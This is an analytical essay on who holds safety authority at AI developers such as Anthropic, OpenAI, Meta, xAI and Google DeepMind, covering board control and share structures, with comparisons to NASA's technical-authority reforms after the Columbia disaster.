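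The Trust's right to elect and remove directors comes from Class T shares, a special class that brings no profits. When Anthropic introduced the arrangement in 2023, it called the Trust an experiment. It expected the trustees to focus on extreme, long-term risks and stay out of ordinary business.

The Trust's power has grown in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the Trust would first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three. The board later expanded to seven seats, and the Trust now elects four of them. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced that his appointment gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority on the board.

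The majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, another of the Trust's directors, resigned in May, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the rules in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie, so Amodei would have won a vote that split along these lines.

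This was a weakness the Trust could fix with one appointment. Finding a director whose other interests don't conflict with Anthropic's can take time, and there is no sign that anyone prevented the trustees from choosing one. But the Trust exists to hold a board majority, and it loses much of its influence when it leaves a seat empty for months.

Anthropic's board chose the original five trustees, who included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors for one-year terms. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, remains from the original group. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees in October as the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist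 Christopher Stubbs.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The description fits the current members, none of whom made their name in AI safety research. That is a disadvantage when the evidence about a model is ambiguous. But Bernanke has run an institution that had to make unpopular decisions under heavy pressure, which may be just as rare a background among alignment researchers.

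### Who can overrule the Trust?

In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company wanted a way to correct an untested design. It said the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power, but did not give the percentages.

AI Lab Watch, a site that tracked the safety practices of AI companies, argued that the Trust might be powerless because Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The argument was partly sound, because the Trust would be easy to defeat if stockholders needed a 60% majority to do so and very secure if they needed 95%. But the lack of published details does not show that the threshold is low.

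The pseudonymous writer loops later found no clause in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, that let other stockholders override the Trust. That power presumably came from the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. An unpublished voting agreement might also have restricted which directors the Trust could choose.

Anthropic then prepared to sell shares to the public. Under the structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US financial regulator, the Trust keeps its right to elect most of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. Trading began on 19 November.

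Therefore, neither ordinary investors nor any single founder can overrule the Trust, but Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can. If he is right, Anthropic has given legal power to the kind of alliance that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, when staff and the ousted founders acted against the directors.

A formal vote has advantages over a revolt. It has a known threshold and takes some time, so the trustees could explain themselves before anyone votes. But employees could also vote against the Trust without threatening to leave, so they would risk much less by opposing it.

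The founders' special share lapses if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust should gain relative power as founders leave. Once the founders' share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that companies have used staggered terms to make hostile takeovers harder.

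### How the Trust would stop a model

If the trustees wanted to stop a release that Amodei supports, the Trust would have no general right to forbid it. The filing specifically denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees also cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out.

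1. Learn about the danger early enough to do something about it.
2. Persuade the directors they have elected to oppose the release.
3. Replace any of those directors who refuse.
4. Have the new majority order a delay or dismiss Amodei.
5. Keep enough support among founders and employees to avoid being overruled or abandoned.

The board has seven seats, so if the other three directors sided with management, all four of the Trust's directors would have to vote together to overrule it. With one seat empty, the Trust would first have to fill it. A director elected by the Trust is also free to disagree with the trustees, and would need to be confident enough in their judgement to oppose the chief executive. This process could easily take longer than the few weeks between a model's final tests and its launch.

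Anthropic's safety framework gives the Trust a quicker way to influence management in a few cases. The Trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers and any decision to go ahead that depends partly on what competitors' models can already do. These powers are useful, but the company can change the framework far more easily than its share structure.

The board's safety and risk committee may matter more in practice. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both directors chosen by the Trust. Anthropic also put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominations and governance committee. Stock-exchange rules normally reserve that committee for independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust, which is meant to restrain management, controls a majority of the board seats.

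### Has either body changed a decision?

Neither the SSC nor the Trust is publicly known to have stopped, delayed or altered a model against management's wishes. Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever halted a release or required a change to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was the SSC's most obvious opportunity to take some credit. But Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributed the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, on the reasons. Neither report mentions the committee, which may have approved the decision, pressed for it in private or heard about it afterwards.

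The Trust has clearly changed who sits on Anthropic's board, but its effect on any particular model is unknown. In February 2026, two months before the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited the removal in a statement accusing the company of abandoning its commitments, and that two Nobel laureates supported the statement. There is no public record of the trustees objecting to the removal, and they may well have agreed with it.

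These bodies may have influence over management even though none is known to have vetoed a decision. If managers expect the SSC to refuse a model, they will fix it before asking, and outsiders will see no sign of the committee's influence. But outsiders would also see no vetoes if managers ignored the committee and it never objected. Kolter could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing how many delays or extra safeguards his committee requires each year. This would reveal almost nothing about individual models.

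### What a board needs besides legal power

A board needs its own sources of information. In 2023, OpenAI's directors depended on what Altman told them and, when they stopped trusting him, on what two of his colleagues gave them. Both had their own disagreements with him, and the directors had few ways to check their accounts independently. A committee that rarely has its own knowledge of the facts tends to follow management's recommendation, whatever its formal powers. Directors can reduce this dependence by talking to safety staff without an executive present, and doing so regularly keeps a private conversation from being a sign of crisis.

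Directors are almost as short of time as they are of information. Kolter is a professor, Narasimhan runs Novartis and Shah leads a large health organisation. In August 2026 Anthropic defended its training plans with a 186-page report, which would take a director more than nine hours to read at three minutes a page. OpenAI released at least three models in September. To judge models properly, a part-time committee will have to choose which releases to examine or insist on receiving the evidence several weeks in advance.

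Staff can do much of this reading and testing, but it matters who employs them. The company must lend OpenAI's non-profit any staff the non-profit reasonably needs. A researcher on loan may know the models very well, but she will hesitate to embarrass the managers who decide on her next promotion. The non-profit's own adviser would be freer to disagree but would know less about recent work inside the company. A committee would probably do best with a few experts of its own and the right to question anyone in research.

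The board also needs a threat it can carry out. The 2023 directors could dismiss the chief executive, but doing so nearly destroyed the company, so the threat would not be very convincing a second time. Halting a release is a much smaller step. Suppose the committee expects a flawed model to do 30 units of damage, on the same invented scale as before, and a month's delay to do five. If the delay also carried a 20% chance of a staff revolt that would do 100, its expected damage would be 25, and it would make sense to order it. At a 30% chance, the expected damage would be 35, and the committee would do better to give way.

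Few researchers would resign over a month's delay, so the chance of a revolt is probably well below 20%. It would rise if the committee blocked one model after another without giving reasons. Some secrecy is unavoidable when the evidence concerns hacking or biological weapons, but the committee can explain its decisions to staff who already have access to the evidence.

Larger conflicts require more preparation. Before trying to remove a chief executive, directors need a successor who has agreed to serve, evidence they can show to others, and some idea of which senior researchers would stay. They also need to know what the main investors will do. Arranging all this in secret is difficult, and a chief executive who hears about it may act first. Directors who routinely choose an emergency successor in advance can avoid part of this problem.

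The attorneys general had bargaining power that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. OpenAI needed to restructure to raise money more easily, and the two states could have challenged the plan in court. They also had lawyers, expert advice and more than a year, and OpenAI's employees could not defeat them by moving to Microsoft. The restructuring is now complete, so the states have lost much of that bargaining power. To enforce the conditions, they would have to detect a violation and take OpenAI to court, which would take longer than releasing a model.

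## What changes when no single owner controls the company?

A controlling owner can settle an argument over safety authority with one decision. When no single owner controls the company, several groups have to agree to a change, or at least not resist it. Changes that strengthen or weaken a safety team should therefore be slower and rarer at these companies. The cases at Google, Meta and xAI mostly fit this idea, but they also fit other explanations.

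### Who controls each company

A controlling owner is a person, or a group acting together, with enough votes to choose the board and settle disputes. They don't need to own most of the company, because some shares carry ten votes and others carry none. The table is current as of early December 2026.

| Company | Who can choose most of the directors | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with more than 61% of the votes | One founder |
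| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, who had 85.1% of the votes before the company listed its shares | One founder |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about 52% between them | Two founders, if they agree |
| OpenAI | The board of its non-profit | Non-profit |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, for four of seven seats; the founders decide the other three | Trust and founders |
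| Microsoft | All shareholders, none of them close to a majority | Scattered shareholders |

The figure for Zuckerberg's share of the votes comes from *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, an investor network. Barchart reported that shareholders rejected a slate of proposals from outside investors at Meta's 2026 annual meeting. It's hard to tell from such defeats what other investors want. A proposal that gets 30% when everyone votes has the support of about 77% of the votes Zuckerberg doesn't hold.

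Page and Brin control Alphabet together. A similar proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, puts their combined share of the votes at 52%, so if they disagreed, other shareholders would decide. Neither runs the company day to day, so the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, probably settles most disputes over Google DeepMind, though the two founders could replace him.

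xAI became part of the rocket company SpaceX on 2 February 2026, and SpaceX sold shares to the public that summer. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board by themselves. Musk holds enough of them to control that election. The 85.1% is from Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). New Space Economy (2026) relays the filing's own remark that Musk is the only person who can fire Musk. Shareholders who disagree with him have to go to arbitration instead of a jury, and they need $1 million of stock or a 3% stake to put forward a proposal.

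At OpenAI, control depends little on the size of a stake. After the restructuring of October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company and the non-profit about 26%, but only the non-profit appoints directors. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public but had not decided when, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). In September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not go public until it could make confident safety claims about its models.

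Altman's reason, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*, was that a listing during such a transition could push the company to put investors' expectations before safety. The worry is sensible, but private investors also expect a return, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from them at the time. Public shareholders wouldn't choose the board either if the non-profit kept its rights. They would influence OpenAI mostly through the share price, which affects the value of employees' shares and how cheaply the company can raise money.

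Anthropic is harder to classify, because the Trust elects most of the directors while the founders control most other votes. The founders gained their special share just before the company listed in November. The company's leaders had never had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. A majority of the seven founders directs that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) pointed out that any four founders can therefore outvote the other three.

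Microsoft gives each share one vote. Its largest shareholders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, each with less than a tenth of the stock. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, also chairs the board and can settle most arguments between teams. But the directors could dismiss him and, unlike at Meta, no single shareholder could prevent it.

### What a controlling owner can do

Suppose the head of safety at Larch's developer wants a veto over internal use, and the founder owns the company. She only has to persuade him. If he agrees, the veto can take effect the next day, and the head of research can complain but has no other body to appeal to. The founder can also abolish the veto a month later after talking to someone else.

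A single owner's control gives everyone in the company a strong reason to seek the owner's attention. The head of research will want to be present when the veto is discussed, and a safety team that never meets the owner may lose authority without a chance to argue. The owner's knowledge also matters more. At a company where several people hold power, a director or senior researcher may be able to stop a chief executive who misunderstands a danger, but a single owner can ignore them both.

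An owner with too much else to do, such as Musk, who runs several companies, leaves much of the real authority to others. Staff then spend their effort guessing what the owner would want, and an executive who claims to know has considerable power.

### What happens without one

In a company with no controlling owner, the head of safety needs the chief executive's support, but this may not be enough. Senior researchers can threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. Investors can make the next funding round harder to raise, and a supplier of computing power can hold the company to a contract that assumes a certain launch date.

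Some invented numbers show why this can either help or hurt a safety team. Suppose that each person whose consent matters has an even chance of agreeing to a proposed change, independently of the others. A controlling owner then approves half of all changes. If three people must all consent, the chance is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

| | One owner decides | Three people must all agree |
|---|---|---|
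| A safety team without a veto gets one | 50% | 12.5% |
| A safety team with a veto keeps it when someone tries to abolish it | 50% | 87.5% |

Obstruction therefore helps a safety team keep the authority it already has but makes it harder to gain authority it still needs. A company that sets up strong safety powers early, before it has many investors and suppliers, can benefit from the difficulty of changing anything later. If it waits until it is large, every group that could block the reform may have something to lose from it.

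The number of people matters less than the rule they decide by. If seven people each independently have an even chance of agreeing and a majority is enough, the proposal passes half the time, as it would with a single owner. If all seven had to agree, it would pass less than 1% of the time. Anthropic's founders decide by majority, so for the votes they control, they resemble a single owner more than seven people with vetoes. They are also old colleagues who left OpenAI together, so their opinions are hardly independent.

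Without a controlling owner, fewer changes succeed, but there aren't necessarily fewer arguments. A team that loses before the chief executive can still try the board, the press, the investors or a regulator, whereas a controlling owner's decision is final. For example, OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general to keep its non-profit in control, but that may not settle the matter. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it difficult to sell shares at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.

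Coalitions also matter more when no one person can make the final decision. A head of safety at such a company would be wise to find out, perhaps months before she proposes anything, which researchers would back her and whether the legal department fears a fine. At a company controlled by its founder, much of that work would be wasted if he had already made up his mind.

### Can investors and suppliers block a safety decision?

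Some critics argue that people inside leading AI companies have little choice, because the investors and cloud companies that pay for computing power will insist on profit. Anthropic is a good test of this claim because its filings include a lot of detail about what it owes and to whom.

Anthropic's main outside shareholders have hardly any votes. After the listing, Amazon had 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, all of it in Class N shares, which don't vote on general matters. Anthropic describes the holders of this class as mainly strategic business partners. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, lists Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among seven companies that bought $26 billion of these shares alongside the public offering. Five of the seven were already selling chips or computing capacity to Anthropic.

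But suppliers also have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on financing, which deliveries trigger payments, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, or almost $6 billion a month. If Anthropic paused its largest models for two months to fix a safety problem, it would still owe about $12 billion while some of its chips sat unused.

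A company's supplier may also be its competitor. Axios reported that Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX, which Musk controls through his shares, also competes with Anthropic's models. If the contract let SpaceX raise the price or withdraw capacity, it could cause trouble for Anthropic without a seat on its board.

The listing reduced this kind of dependence, at least for a while. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale, enough to cover some 20 months of payments at the current rate. Google and AMD also immediately paid $12.5 billion that they had previously promised only under certain conditions. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic already had $131 billion in hand before the sale. A company with that much cash can afford a pause, so a shortage of money would be a poor reason for its executives to refuse one. Zinner cautioned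 that suppliers' rights don't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

The people who control a company may use their freedom from investors in different ways. Anthropic's filing warned that its structure could produce decisions that conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times. Yet Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took Anthropic's core business plan to be AI that helps build better AI, and noted the company's claim that it would lose to rivals without this, so the founders may feel competitive pressure even if no shareholder can dismiss them.

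### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders thought a single corporation shouldn't control the powerful AI they hoped to build, and they spent years negotiating for more autonomy. One of their ideas was a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups.

In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had called off the talks, and that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had told staff the month before. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and how Google used it. DeepMind said publicly that it had explored different structures within Alphabet over the years, that the partnership had been extremely successful, and that it still had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support.

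DeepMind's researchers were among the hardest in the world to replace, but Google, which owned the company, still refused them what they wanted. It took years to refuse, presumably because it wanted to keep people who might leave if it answered too bluntly. A controlling owner can end a dispute at once, but it may prefer to leave the dispute open when staff have good prospects elsewhere.

DeepMind's finances may also explain why it did not become independent. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. A laboratory that dependent on one source of funds would have struggled to become independent even if that source had been a group of scattered investors. To find out whether ownership mattered, one would need to know whether DeepMind had a credible offer of outside funding and whether Google then refused to let it go.

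DeepMind's founders probably had mixed motives for seeking independence. It could have kept a dangerous technology away from a company that might misuse it, and it would also have given DeepMind's leaders more power over their own work. It is also unclear whether the world would be safer if they had become independent. The laboratory would still have needed chips and money, and its managers might have faced less scrutiny than Google's did.

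DeepMind's leaders gained authority another way in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. This gave him far more computing power and influence over Google's products than he would probably have had at an independent DeepMind. It also made him responsible for delivering those products, creating the conflict of interest that a separate structure might have prevented.

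### Meta's risk reviews and AI laboratories

For years, Meta employees reviewed new features for risks to privacy, children and public debate before release. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision without human review, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

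Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. The documents suggested Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. A former executive told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny meant higher risks. In October Meta cut jobs in the organisation that carried out the reviews, saying automation had made those jobs unnecessary.

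The change moved authority from reviewers to product teams. A reviewer can ask an awkward question that isn't on the form and hold up a launch until somebody answers it. Automation may still be an improvement for simple changes. If nine out of ten reviews were routine, a reviewer freed from them could spend ten times as long on each of the others, provided that Meta kept the reviewer, which the October cuts make less likely.

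The limits on Meta's plan seem to have come mainly from law. A 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires the company to review new products for privacy risks. Meta also told staff that decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with its Irish headquarters. Neither Zuckerberg's votes nor his employees' objections could change those obligations quickly.

Outside shareholders had less success than regulators. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting activists who had raised the subject at its annual meetings. The activists might have won earlier if Meta's shares had carried equal votes. But unequal votes are unlikely to be the whole reason they failed, because shareholder proposals about AI have also failed at Microsoft, where no founder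 can block them.

Zuckerberg has reorganised Meta's AI research even more quickly. After a disappointing model in spring 2025, he put $14.3 billion into the data company Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs. By August it had four divisions. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI units but spared the new team building its most capable models. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

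Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who had led Meta's research for years, left the company soon afterwards. He told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved with the disappointing model and sidelined the whole organisation that produced it. LeCun had lost influence and was starting his own company, so he wasn't neutral. But the hirings and cuts are public, and they show how quickly a controlling owner can rebuild an organisation around new people.

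This mainly shows how quickly Meta can shift power between teams, since it wasn't a dispute over safety authority. A safety team there could gain or lose its powers in a single summer, as the AI laboratories did. Its members could do little to stop such a change unless a law required their work or Zuckerberg changed his mind.

### Safety staff at xAI

Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade. He founded xAI in 2023, and in February 2025 the company published a draft of its safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework in August.

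Around the end of 2025, people used xAI's model Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children. CNN reported in January 2026 that Musk had pushed back against restrictions on Grok, and that three safety staff, including the head of product safety, Vincent Stark, had left in the preceding weeks. The following month The Verge quoted a former employee who called safety "a dead org" at xAI. Another former employee thought Musk wanted a less restrained model because he saw safety measures as censorship.

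Musk answered that safety was everybody's job. He thought a separate department with no power would only reassure outsiders, and he pointed out that neither Tesla nor SpaceX had one. He attributed other departures that month to a reorganisation meant to help xAI work faster.

He is right that a safety department without power achieves little, and a company in which every engineer takes responsibility for safety may do better than one that leaves it to a few specialists. But someone still has to run the tests and decide whether a worrying result should delay a release. When safety is "everybody's job", an engineer with a deadline will usually put the deadline first. The comparison with SpaceX also omits that American regulators license its launches, while no regulator has to approve a new version of Grok.

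Ownership may explain why the staff could do so little. If Musk disagreed with the people working on safety, they had no independent board or large shareholder to turn to. Regulators in several countries had more effect. After they opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, X restricted the editing of pictures of real people.

Other explanations are nearly as good. xAI was younger than its rivals and trying to catch up, so it might have neglected safety under any owner. Musk has strong views on what chatbots should be allowed to say, and another controlling owner could have used the same votes to build the industry's largest safety team. OpenAI, which had no controlling founder, lost many more safety researchers in 2024. The departures from xAI are too few for statistical analysis, and the people who described its culture had all either left or spoken anonymously.

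### Why these companies are hard to compare

The table of owners has only six companies, and they differ in almost everything else. Microsoft was founded in 1975 and xAI in 2023. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft earn large profits from advertising or software, so they can delay an AI model without running out of money. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI. Some companies sell mainly to businesses, which may punish an unreliable model sooner than people who use a chatbot for fun.

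The founders also chose their companies' ownership structures. People who worry about the dangers of AI are more likely to set up a trust or a non-profit and to hire safety researchers. If Anthropic turned out to protect its safety staff better than Meta does, the reason might be its founders' concern for safety rather than the Trust they set up.

Companies with every type of ownership have closed or broken up teams that worked on safety or ethics. Meta, which has a controlling founder, did so in 2023, as did Microsoft, whose shares are widely held. OpenAI did so several times under its non-profit. These cases are strong evidence that no one type of ownership is enough to protect a safety team. They are weaker evidence about whether ownership affects how often companies close such teams, because nobody knows how many closures executives proposed but failed to carry out.

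News reports make the comparison even harder, because reporters hear about a reorganisation from the people who lost out. A founder who quietly gave his safety team more power would attract little attention. Even if controlling owners strengthened safety authority as often as they weakened it, the public record would probably contain mostly cases of weakening.

### Evidence that would separate ownership from the rest

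The best evidence would come from a company whose ownership changed while its leaders and products stayed the same. Anthropic comes fairly close. Its founders gained a majority of the general vote in November 2026, and they will lose it if enough of them leave. Researchers could compare disputes over safety authority before and after each change, measuring how long they lasted, how many people had to agree, and how often someone reopened the matter within a year.

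Researchers would need another company for comparison. Suppose that the average dispute at Anthropic took twelve weeks before the listing and takes six after it, while the average at OpenAI falls from twelve weeks to ten over the same period. The whole industry may have become faster, which would account for two weeks of the six-week drop at Anthropic. The other four could be an effect of ownership or, equally, of the $117 billion that Anthropic received at the same time, so researchers should look separately at disputes in which money played no part.

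When SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, xAI's corporate form changed, but Musk controlled both companies before and after the merger. A change in control therefore couldn't be the reason if the treatment of safety staff changed sharply afterwards. If their treatment stayed the same, that would fit the idea that the owner matters more than the legal structure.

When one owner controls a company, safety authority is likely to grow or shrink faster and further than at other companies, following shifts in the owner's opinion. So researchers should also look for changes in both directions. They could test this by listing every proposed transfer of safety authority at Meta and Microsoft over five years, including the ones that failed. If that authority repeatedly grew and shrank at Meta but barely changed at Microsoft, ownership would be a good candidate for the cause. If it changed at about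 the same pace at both, the chief executive's character or competition would deserve more attention.

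## What happened when other industries moved safety authority?

NASA, BP and Boeing each took safety authority away from managers who also had schedules or budgets to meet, but only after people had died. NASA's version has lasted more than twenty years, although the agency rewrote it almost immediately. In banking, where there are many more cases to compare, strong and independent risk officers are associated with better results, but the statistics can't prove that independence was the cause.

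| | NASA | BP | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, 7 deaths | Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, 11 deaths | Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, 346 deaths |
| Who lost authority | Managers of the shuttle programme | Managers of the operating businesses | Heads of business units and aircraft programmes |
| Who gained it | Selected engineers, and later whole engineering departments | A central safety function | The chief engineer and a new safety organisation |
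| Who settles disputes | NASA's administrator | The chief executive | The chief executive, with a board committee watching |

### NASA after Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home two weeks later. Foam had come off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

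The official inquiry blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. It found that NASA had put cost and schedule ahead of safety, and one member told Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". The inquiry therefore called for an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters. According to Spaceflight Now, the authority would set technical standards, verify that a shuttle was ready for launch and decide which events counted as anomalies. Only the authority could grant waivers, which allow a shuttle to fly without meeting a requirement. The power over anomalies would have mattered a great deal for Columbia, because classifying lost foam as routine means deciding that it needs no investigation.

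The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took the idea of separate approval for waivers partly from the US Navy's submarine programme. The reasoning, according to a U.S. Department of Energy transcript, was that this creates a balance of power between engineers and programme managers. Harold Gehman, who led the board, expected cost and schedule pressure to return within 18 months. He wanted a process that would still work then without top managers intervening, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. The board also asked for annual reports to Congress so that NASA couldn't quietly drop the reform once the shuttle was flying again.

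NASA was slow to set up the new authority. In January 2004 the Return to Flight Task Group (2004), which checked NASA's progress, found that the plan was still some way from implementation. When the authority started work, it consisted of individual experts called warrant holders, to whom the chief engineer delegated his powers. Their pay came from a central pool, and they did not report to programme managers. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had the same standing as a programme manager, and either could take a disagreement to headquarters.

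A technical assistant in the space station programme complained at a 2005 conference that the reform had "no buy-in at the grassroots level" because ordinary staff might not have had a chance to take part, SpaceNews reported. Others thought the reform had changed too little. In June 2005 the Return to Flight Task Group (2005) accepted NASA's plan for organisational change, but seven of its 26 members added a critique of about 20 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Seen as Improving but With a Ways to Go*.

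Those seven (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) described several ways managers got round the rules in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*. At a design review that February, a senior programme manager remarked that items didn't have to be certified to fly, and nobody contradicted him. The fuel tank team had many unfinished items that would normally have needed waivers. It proposed listing them in a "Verification Limitations Document" instead, which would have made the number of unmet requirements harder to see. The head of NASA's new engineering safety centre formally asked for a pause so that outsiders could check the computer models of flying debris. The programme ignored him, though the centre and others later carried out limited reviews.

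The critique covered NASA's leadership in general, so it is only indirect evidence about the warrant holders. It also acknowledged having the benefit of hindsight, but it was finished before the next launch, in July 2005. During that launch, the redesigned tank again shed a large piece of foam. The foam missed the shuttle, but NASA stopped flying for another year.

Michael Griffin, who had become NASA's administrator that spring, then moved technical authority from the warrant holders to the existing engineering departments and the chief engineers assigned to each project. Under his system, the technical authority certified that the requirements were good enough for safe flight, the programme manager certified that the shuttle met them, and the safety office confirmed that the programme manager was right. Griffin complained that some engineers outside the programmes believed they owned every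 requirement, including those on what a mission should achieve. He wrote that the programmes owned those mission requirements unless his own office overruled them, which would be "a big deal". In minutes published by NASA (2007), he reminded the directors of NASA's research centres that they did not run the programmes, and told programme leaders that they did not run the centres.

Placing the authority in an engineering department is a reasonable answer to the worry that nobody knows who is responsible. It also made the authority less separate from the programme, because the department works with the programme every day and depends on it for much of its business. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* list three such authorities: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health.

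Griffin's arrangement soon faced a hard test before the launch of the shuttle mission STS-121 in July 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed flying until engineers had redesigned another part of the tank's foam. The disagreement went up to Griffin, who decided to fly, as he recounts in NASA's *From the Administrator* (2013). The crew returned safely. Although the objectors had no veto, the process worked in the sense that the person with the final say heard their objection and had to take responsibility for rejecting it.

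The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing a crew, but this says little about whether the reform worked. By the time of the accident NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk had stayed exactly the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been

(1 − 2/113)²² ≈ 68%

So the good record was likely even if moving the authority had achieved nothing.

The system still had defenders in 2025, when 287 current and former NASA employees signed a protest against budget cuts. *Nearly 300 NASA scientists sign 'Voyager Declaration'* reports that one of their main concerns was the weakening of technical authority. Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration* opposes changing it for any reason other than safety. An anonymous employee told CNN, in a story carried by KVIA, that the system lets staff take a technical disagreement to someone other than their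 own project manager. Staff don't usually risk their jobs for a procedure they consider useless, though people who feared cuts had reason to defend any rule that protected their work.

### How an independent authority can lose its influence

In 2005 NASA asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to work out how the warrant-holder system might fail. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, identified four kinds of risk:

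- The authority approves something unsafe.
- It forbids something safe, which holds up NASA's work and costs the authority support.
- It takes so long to decide that the decision makes little difference.
- It decides well, but nobody acts on the decision.

The researchers applied these to each part of NASA and listed about 250 specific risks. To find out which mattered most, they built a computer simulation of the shuttle programme with nine connected parts, such as launch rate, safety staffing and the authority's credibility. They ran it 200 times, varying the assumptions about the authority by up to 30% in either direction.

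In more than three-quarters of the runs the authority kept risk low for decades. It still lost some effectiveness, because success made safety look like a solved problem and managers moved resources elsewhere. In the other runs the authority gained influence quickly and then collapsed:

1. It starts with too few staff, too little money or too little support from above.
2. Problems arrive faster than its experts can investigate them, so they cut corners.
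3. Poor investigations lead to poor fixes, which cause more incidents.
4. Accidents finally persuade managers to spend more on safety, but by then the authority has lost so much credibility that it can't make good use of the money.
5. Overwhelmed staff issue large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

Failed fixes add to the workload. As a hypothetical example, suppose 50 new problems arrive each month, and 20% of fixes fail and those problems come back a month later. The workload settles at 50/(1 − 0.2), or about 63 problems a month. If rushing raises the failure rate to 40%, the workload climbs to about 83, and staff have to rush even more.

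The simulation also suggested that the number of waivers is a poor warning sign, because waivers pile up only once risk is already rising fast. The number of problems under investigation changes earlier. Dulac and colleagues thought one of the most promising indicators was whether the authority could still recruit the best people, since employees know which jobs carry prestige.

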